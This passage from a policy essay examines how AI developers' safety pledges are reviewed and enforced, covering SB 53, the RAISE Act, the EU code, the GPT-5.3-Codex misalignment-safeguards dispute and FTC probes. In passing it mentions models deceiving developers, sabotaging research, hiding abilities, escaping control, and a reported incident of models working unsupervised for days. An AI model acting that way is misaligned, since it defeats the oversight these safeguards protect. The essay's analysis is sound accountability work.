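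Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports cover the clearest conflicts of interest, including romantic relationships and shared homes, but not friendships or the hope of a future job. METR's record offers some reassurance that it isn't mainly trying to please Anthropic. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, reported a counting error, and disagreed with the company about whether its models might have crossed an important threshold.

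The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor acts for a government, and the bank can't dismiss the supervisor. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR has no power to delay a model. METR can publish its conclusions and complain about redactions, which would embarrass the company but not stop it. Even an honest evaluator therefore has a reason to word bad news carefully, because losing access would mean losing the chance to find the next problem.

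In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thought people were discussing audits of AI companies before the science was ready, because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, for example. If an evaluator's verdict rests on judgement, people need to see the evidence to argue with it, so even a trustworthy evaluator only partly makes up for heavy redaction. Cotra wanted that evidence to be public.

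### Reviews of compliance

Cotra's objection applies much less to procedural promises. Checking whether a company tested a model before releasing it, or whether a committee met, doesn't require a science of misalignment. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Homewood, Williams and colleagues, proposes that an independent party assess whether a developer is following its own safety framework. It describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, which differ in who the reviewers are, what information they use, how they judge compliance and how much they publish.

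Anthropic's yearly procedural review is close to the minimalist end. A more useful review would mark each duty in the framework as kept, broken or impossible to judge, and include a public summary. If a reviewer with full access couldn't tell whether the company had kept a promise, the problem would be the promise's wording, and the company could no longer say that outsiders just lacked information.

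Homewood and colleagues acknowledged that reviews create security risks. A reviewer who checks how a company protects its model weights also learns a lot about how to steal them. Companies can reduce this risk by making reviewers work on site and on company equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do with some evaluators. They can't eliminate it, but they already accept a similar risk each time they hire an engineer. Security is therefore a poor reason to refuse all reviews, though it is a good reason to limit what reviewers take off site.

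Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for large ones. Staff have to find records, explain them and answer questions, and Anthropic has said that working with METR took considerable scientific and engineering support. OpenAI and Anthropic can't plausibly claim that they can't afford a review, but a company with a few dozen employees might reasonably ask for a shorter one.

Independence is the hardest problem, because a company that picks and pays its reviewer can pick a lenient one. It would help to require the trust's approval, as Anthropic does for reviews of Risk Reports, and for reviewers to refuse payment, as Transluce has. But unpaid reviewers still need other funding, and few organisations have the necessary expertise. METR was the obvious candidate for a while, but it explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited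 anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Companies may also avoid commissioning reviews to protect their reputation, since a developer that commissions none has fewer lapses to admit. If critics treat every disclosed lapse as a scandal, they will discourage companies from looking for lapses.

### What staff can report

Employees often know about a broken promise long before a reviewer arrives, but they may have a lot to lose by speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

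Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents containing such terms. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company was removing them from its standard agreements.

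Terms like these make it hard to interpret former employees' silence. Before May 2024, silence from people who had left OpenAI was not reliable evidence that the company was keeping its promises, because many of them had signed away the right to speak or to explain why they weren't speaking.

Anthropic now promises in its policy that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, or from revealing that they signed such a clause. This commitment is falsifiable and fairly verifiable, because a single former employee with a contradictory contract could show that Anthropic had broken it. But it doesn't cover confidentiality, so a former employee who is free to say publicly that Anthropic neglected its security might still face legal trouble for publishing the documents that prove it.

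The policy provides anonymous reporting channels and promises current staff protection from retaliation. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on Risk Reports and releases. Anthropic must investigate promptly, keep a record, and update the board every quarter on all reports of possible noncompliance, including those it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public but doesn't have to.

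An employee who has lost faith in these channels could go to a journalist or, where the law protects it, to a regulator. Another option is an outside evaluator working inside the company, who already has clearance and knows what to ask. Anthropic's arrangement with METR may come to work this way, but at OpenAI this route would be risky. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

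## When the law holds a company to its pledge

A regulator can act on a tip about a broken pledge only if a law makes the pledge binding. Few American laws did so before 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect. The act requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide most of what those frameworks contain. Its effect on a pledge therefore depends on where the company wrote the pledge and how easily the company can change it.

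### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The main duties fall on large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to comply matters most here because breaking the framework, which risked embarrassment in 2025, now also violates California law.

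The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The act therefore does little to enforce pledges on other subjects, such as OpenAI's old ban on military customers.

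A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.

That deadline would have made it harder for Google to defend its three-week delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, except when it gives access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have claimed that exception for its "experimental" release, but it fits a free public app poorly.

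SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread a clause has still failed to comply.

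Only California's Attorney General can sue for these violations. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. The act doesn't specify whether a breach lasting two months counts as one violation or many.

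The act protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the developer has violated the act. The developer cannot use a contract or retaliation to stop these reports, so a confidentiality agreement cannot keep these employees from reporting that the company broke its framework. The protection doesn't cover talking to journalists, and it excludes many engineers, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

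### What the company still controls

A framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. For example, it could write that it seeks outside assessment whenever its chief executive thinks this would be useful. That pledge would arguably address the subject, but it would be almost impossible to break.

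Under SB 53, the company can also weaken its framework, for example by deleting a duty to pause, as long as it publishes the new text and gives reasons. But if it breaks the duty before deleting it, it has violated the act.

Even here, companies have some room to act on a change before publishing it, because the 30-day limit runs from the date of the change. Suppose a company adopts a looser framework on 1 March, releases a model under it on 2 March and publishes the framework on 31 March. The company could argue that it complied throughout, but the Attorney General could answer that it had to follow the old published framework until 31 March. The act doesn't settle the point. Anthropic's voluntary rule on publishing new versions doesn't allow this gap.

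SB 53 also doesn't require a redline or a full list of changes. A company could justify the main revision, not mention a smaller cut, and later argue that the cut wasn't material. But the Attorney General could challenge that argument in court. When OpenAI published an incomplete list of changes in April 2025, critics could only complain.

An earlier draft of the act required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final act does not require audits. Instead, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

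The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another limit of the law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and in August asked California to add to the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

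### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's model. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but its deadline for reporting a safety incident is 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state that has enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

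The European Union specifies more of what a safety pledge should contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can show they have done so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the act another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

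The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might document this process, from identifying and analysing risks to deciding whether to accept them.

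The company still chooses its own standard of acceptable risk. But it has to send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and record how and why it changes the text, so officials can question a vague standard or an unexplained cut. The public may see only summaries, which leaves outsiders with less to read than in California, although the regulator gets more information.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
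|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

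For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

The law has not yet held a company to its pledge. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California would be hardest hit, because it had passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other state. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The administration can challenge state laws in court or press Congress to override them, but companies still have to obey them until one of those efforts succeeds.

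In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would block certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models".

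SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a bill like this could suspend its main duties. If federal law required a company to disclose its risks but not to follow its own framework, breaking the framework could become lawful again in California. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (December 2026), Smith expected the mix of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though she thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

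### Two frameworks at each company

Anyone trying to use these laws first has to find the right document, because OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework written for regulators and another they describe as voluntary.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53 and which also covers its obligations under the European code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy.

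The legal documents are broader in some respects. OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation, which isn't one of the three categories of danger that the Preparedness Framework tracks. It also covers nuclear and radiological risks, which the Preparedness Framework leaves in a category for further research. Anthropic's compliance framework covered cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats when it was published. Two months later, the RSP stopped covering radiological and nuclear risks, and GovAI noted that Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations at the same time. Someone who read only the RSP might think Anthropic no longer made any commitments about those dangers.

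Some of the best-known promises are in the voluntary documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes its promise to halt development of a Critical model, and Anthropic's RSP includes its promises about outside reviewers, staff access to Risk Reports and matching rivals' safeguards. If the companies' division between voluntary and compliance documents holds up legally, California can enforce these promises as framework duties only where the compliance documents repeat them.

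It is uncertain whether the law allows this division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI can't exempt one document from the law by naming another as its framework. OpenAI could reply that the act requires "a" framework and that it has published one. The company's position seems somewhat stronger, because otherwise the state would be enforcing every safety document a developer writes, including those that promise more than the law requires.

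SB 53 bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements about its voluntary promises to manage that risk. If OpenAI publicly claimed to have halted work on a model under its Preparedness Framework when it hadn't, the claim could violate the act even if the failure to halt did not.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A test of the new law came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of the company's benchmarks for hacking ability. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied its cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

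The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out the misalignment safeguards its Preparedness Framework required, which are meant to protect the company from a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. At the time, OpenAI had not published its separate compliance document, and the group argued that the framework was binding under California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response.

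The disagreement is over two neighbouring columns in OpenAI's framework. The column of safeguards for High cybersecurity calls for protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no other condition. The condition OpenAI relied on is in the column describing the risks, which says that a model able to get around technical restrictions could undermine OpenAI's control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

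The Midas Project read the safeguards column by itself, so that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the protections if OpenAI used the model widely inside the company. OpenAI read the columns together, so that the protections were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

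OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it, and the only misalignment risk listed there involves long-range autonomy. But OpenAI wrote a condition about large-scale internal use into the safeguards column and could have added autonomy to it. OpenAI's reading also means the disputed line adds fairly little to another table in the framework, which already suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category.

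An earlier reader with no stake in the dispute understood the line much as the Midas Project did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) summarised it as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". That caution seems about right, because the critics' reading is the more natural one but not the only one possible.

OpenAI's case is weaker on the facts. Even under its own reading, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admitted it had no robust tests for this. It relied on substitutes and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that if OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, it should have assumed the model had it, which is the approach OpenAI had taken to hacking.

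The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the results of simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires the ability to carry out an entire serious attack, including deceiving people when necessary, so a model could work for many hours and still not meet it.

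If the duty did apply, OpenAI would have had trouble claiming it had complied. The company was monitoring internal use of its coding models only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this didn't prevent harm in the way an adequate case for internal safety would require.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding was public by early December 2026. A court would have to decide whose reading of the framework counts. If a company's unpublished intention could override the ordinary meaning of its text, outsiders would have little reason to rely on the text. But a judge might hesitate to penalise a company over a clause that careful readers found ambiguous.

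The argument returned after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. By then OpenAI had published its separate compliance framework. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, although her February article had treated its promises as legally binding. The Preparedness Framework's legal status had become less certain without any change to its wording.

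### False claims and vague praise

Consumer-protection law can cover pledges that SB 53 misses, because it doesn't depend on which document contains them. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

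Specific claims are easier to pursue because officials can compare them with records. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, but it has released some without those tests. Officials could use the release dates and the testers' contracts to prove the claim false. If the developer instead advertises that safety is at the heart of everything it does, no record could disprove it. Courts often treat such claims as puffery, a boast that reasonable customers don't take literally.

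The FTC's case against the video-call company Zoom, which it settled in 2020, concerned a specific promise. Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people on a call can unlock it. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. The FTC would have had a much harder case if Zoom had promised only to take privacy seriously.

Unlike Zoom's claim, many AI safety pledges concern future conduct. A promise to pause isn't deceptive merely because the company later changes its mind and announces it. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to pause, or kept advertising the promise after secretly abandoning it. The FTC would also have to show that the pledge was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. Customers may care whether a chatbot protects their data, but it is less clear that many choose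 one because of how its developer monitors models internally.

A first deception case against a company usually ends in an order to stop, and the larger penalties come if the company breaks the order. This makes deception law slow, but an order can turn a loose promise into a precise obligation that a regulator checks.

States have similar laws. In a multistate letter about Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure and isolated. Investigators can check a company's claim that a system is isolated, because whether the system can reach the internet is a question of fact.

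In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer-protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and disclosed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force changes to its models.

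These demands let the FTC obtain internal records that the public can't see and compare them with what the companies told customers. They aren't findings that either company deceived anyone. The agency may conclude that the problem was unfair conduct rather than deception, such as careless testing that harmed other people, in which case the wording of the pledges would matter less.

### Does liability make pledges vaguer?

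If a company can be punished for breaking a precise promise but not a vague one, its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had violated SB 53, but objected that the law was punishing it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A developer with a weaker framework could have released the same model without legal trouble.

The separate compliance documents fit this argument. OpenAI describes its document as meeting "baseline" requirements and leaves its more demanding practices in a voluntary one. But the companies also had another reason to write new documents, because California and Europe ask them to cover subjects that the old frameworks didn't. Showing that fear of liability led to weaker wording would require comparing each duty in the two documents.

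Mowshowitz also considered the fines too small to matter, and wouldn't have delayed the model by even a day to avoid them. That weakens the first objection, because a fine too small to make a company keep its promise wouldn't make it rewrite the promise either. Companies are more likely to feel pressure from the embarrassment of breaking the law and from the documents an investigation might uncover. Larger fines would make them more careful to keep their specific promises, but also more reluctant to make any.

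The law could require specific content, so that a company can't escape liability by writing less. If every large developer had to obtain outside tests before release, a vague framework would offer no advantage. But lawmakers would have to choose the tests, and a fixed rule can become outdated, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing schedule. A bad rule is also harder to fix in a statute than in a company's framework. AEI supports mandatory transparency as a starting point partly because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

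The European code comes closer to a workable compromise, since it requires companies to set their own standards of acceptable risk in advance and defend them to a regulator. American states could require something similar without choosing the tests themselves. If a developer's safeguards depend on a model's ability, the developer would have to publish how it measures that ability and apply the safeguards whenever the measurement was inconclusive. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have relied on the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy until it had a test good enough to show this.

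## Writing a pledge that is hard to weaken silently

A developer that no longer wants to keep a safety pledge can break it openly, announce a change, or let it lapse without saying so. Fines apply to only some of these cases, so the choice depends largely on how each option would affect the developer's reputation. The people who write pledges can't control how angry the public gets when a developer backs out, but they can make it much easier to notice when one does so silently.

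### What each way out costs

A visible breach usually brings some bad press, as xAI found when it missed its own three-month deadline. An announced retreat can do more damage to a developer's reputation, because explaining the change gives critics an occasion to complain and a text to quote. When Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one reader commented that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

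A company that silently lets a pledge lapse loses reputation only if somebody finds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would lose 10 units of reputation by announcing the retreat, and 30 if a silent lapse were discovered, because that looks sneaky. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected loss from silence is 6 units, so the company does better by keeping quiet. Announcing the retreat becomes the better choice only when the chance of discovery rises above one in three.

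Karnofsky argued that safety policies don't have to be ironclad to work, because companies will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. That seems right, but a company risks little embarrassment if nobody remembers the standard.

### A thousand climate targets

The best evidence on silent lapses comes from climate policy. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked what became of companies' promises to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used annual company surveys from CDP, an organisation that collects climate data. Their sample was 1,041 companies with targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

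Jiang and colleagues counted a target as met if the company reported reaching it, failed if the company's 2021 survey showed that it had fallen short, and disappeared if the company stopped mentioning the unfinished target before then. They excluded companies that had stopped answering the survey altogether, so the companies whose targets disappeared were still reporting to CDP but had dropped the target from their answers.

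| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

For every company that reported missing its target, more than three stopped mentioning theirs. Finnair was one of them. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements didn't mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

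Some of these companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, so not all of them were hiding a failure. But for companies that had promised to cut their total emissions, the researchers could work out the result from disclosed emissions, and 63% would have missed their targets. The pandemic doesn't explain many of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

Companies faced very few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of them acknowledged the failure, and 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, press sentiment or shareholder proposals, and no general fall in environmental ratings. Yet the companies' ratings and press coverage had improved when they first announced their targets. Setting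 targets remains popular. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of those targets are at risk.

The three failures the press covered were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all admitted them in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's about 6% worse, and both companies later faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two companies' share prices are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues worried that the public may end up punishing companies that admit failure more than those that hide it.

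Press attention may discourage companies from letting targets disappear. Targets vanished at 24% of the companies whose emissions got above-median press coverage, compared with 37% of the others. Legal pressure may have the opposite effect. In countries that required environmental disclosure, targets vanished at 34% of companies, compared with 22% elsewhere. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies under more pressure to meet a target would rather drop it than miss it. Another is that companies elsewhere reported their successes less reliably, which is possible because the study relied on companies' own reports.

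### A code of conduct without penalties

The chemical industry's public standing in the United States fell steadily after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a joint pledge, the Responsible Care programme, and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks. The association could expel a member for persistently ignoring the code, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had never done so.

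King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies. They compared 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that American factories have to file with the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved no faster than non-members. Some results suggested that members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade studied, so members could point to real progress even though non-members had improved at least as much.

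King and Lenox thought such a code could act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. They contrasted it with a nuclear industry programme that another scholar had judged highly successful. The nuclear programme covered fewer companies, they competed less, and a government regulator could shut down a plant. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties, and "informed outsiders" to apply them. The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. By 2002 it had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

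### How far this applies to AI

The share of AI pledges that silently lapse could be well above or below the 31% for climate targets. Researchers could count the climate targets that vanished because an emissions target has a number and a date, and CDP asks about it every year. AI developers answer no such survey, and many of their pledges have no deadline, so a lapse should be harder to spot. But there are only a dozen or so important developers, and journalists and campaigners read their policies closely. The incentive probably carries over, because AI developers also get most of the credit for a pledge on the day they announce it.

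King and Lenox's chemical study is a better guide to joint pledges, such as those AI developers have made to the White House. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) pointed out that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others. Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and California's law allows fines but not shutdowns. No one could repeat the chemical study for AI today, because developers don't have to report comparable figures on their safeguards.

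### Does shaming reward companies that promise nothing?

If critics condemn every broken promise, a developer's safest course is to make none. A company that makes ten specific pledges and breaks two may well be more careful than one that makes no pledges, but only the first will appear on a list of promise-breakers. Karnofsky's essay suggests that this worry is realistic, since he wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought it dishonourable to loosen one later.

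Critics can respond by also counting a missing pledge against a developer. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* said they had criticised other developers for having no policy, so as not to discourage Anthropic from publishing one. A scorecard could list the safeguards every developer ought to have and mark each as never promised, promised, or carried out. Breaking a promise would then look no worse than never making one. But somebody has to choose what goes on the list, and promises alone shouldn't earn much credit, because they are easy to make.

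Another reply is to treat an honest revision more kindly than a breach. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each change on its merits, so that it would be hard to change "good policies for bad reasons". This is fair for announced changes, but people can't judge a change they haven't heard about. In the invented example, if critics were gentler and the penalty for an announced retreat were only 5 units, a company would expect to lose less by being honest once the chance of discovery passed one in six. But if critics are so gentle that retreating carries no penalty, the pledge won't restrain the company.

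Companies can also avoid some retreats by promising less. AI Lab Watch advised developers to distinguish their plans from binding commitments. For safeguards that would be burdensome and ineffective if only one company adopted them, it suggested promising to adopt them if all the other leading developers did, and explaining what assurance of this would be enough.

None of this removes the advantage that developers gain by promising nothing. A legal minimum for every large developer would reduce that advantage, and companies could still compete to exceed the minimum. But they may instead treat it as all anyone can ask of them.

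### Features that make silence noticeable

Fixed dates are the simplest protection, because anyone can notice a missed one. But staff may rush the work to meet them, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing rule. Specific targets can also distort priorities. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old security standard had led the company to focus on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and worried that it had neglected many smaller improvements.

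A recurring report is stronger than a single deadline because the company has to return to the subject. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous one. The August 2026 report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapons filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of this otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assuming that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". He also complained of having another 186 pages to read. Long reports take a lot of staff time, and readers can easily miss bad news in them.

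Naming the person who decides whether the company has met a pledge also has drawbacks. That person may take the blame for a decision that many people shaped, and may become too cautious about putting anything in writing.

Exceptions are less dangerous if a company must announce that it is using them. Under METR's original proposal, a developer that used the exception for cases where rivals are reckless had to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone down that language, because test results rarely show that a danger is immediate. But if using an exception requires an alarming statement, a company will look for a reading of the rule under which it doesn't need the exception.

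A notice period gives people time to object before a weaker rule takes effect. Ryan Greenblatt argued for advance notice after Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. In his view, much of the value of a published policy is that people can comment on it in advance and press for a better one, which they can't do if the company changes it at the last minute. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes have to make a last-minute change, but thought people should by default hold the change somewhat against the company, especially if it didn't explain itself well.

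The best argument against a notice period is that companies learn most about a danger as it gets closer, so an honest developer may discover late that a lower standard is enough. A notice period still lets the developer lower the standard, but not overnight. With 60 days' notice, Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 July, and the company would have had to launch Opus 4 under the old standard or wait. The drawback is that a bad rule stays in force for two months after everyone agrees it is bad. Companies should therefore be free to tighten a rule immediately, although people will disagree about whether some revisions tighten a rule or weaken it.

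Keeping old versions of the pledge online takes almost no effort. The most burdensome feature is an outside body that declares when a model has reached a threshold. It would deal with Karnofsky's complaint that companies avoid declaring that a threshold has been reached if doing so forces them to stop. But the body would need access to some of the company's most sensitive information, and its mistakes could delay safe work. The company could also withhold evidence, so the body needs the right to announce that it couldn't tell whether the model had reached the threshold.

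### Anthropic's graded goals

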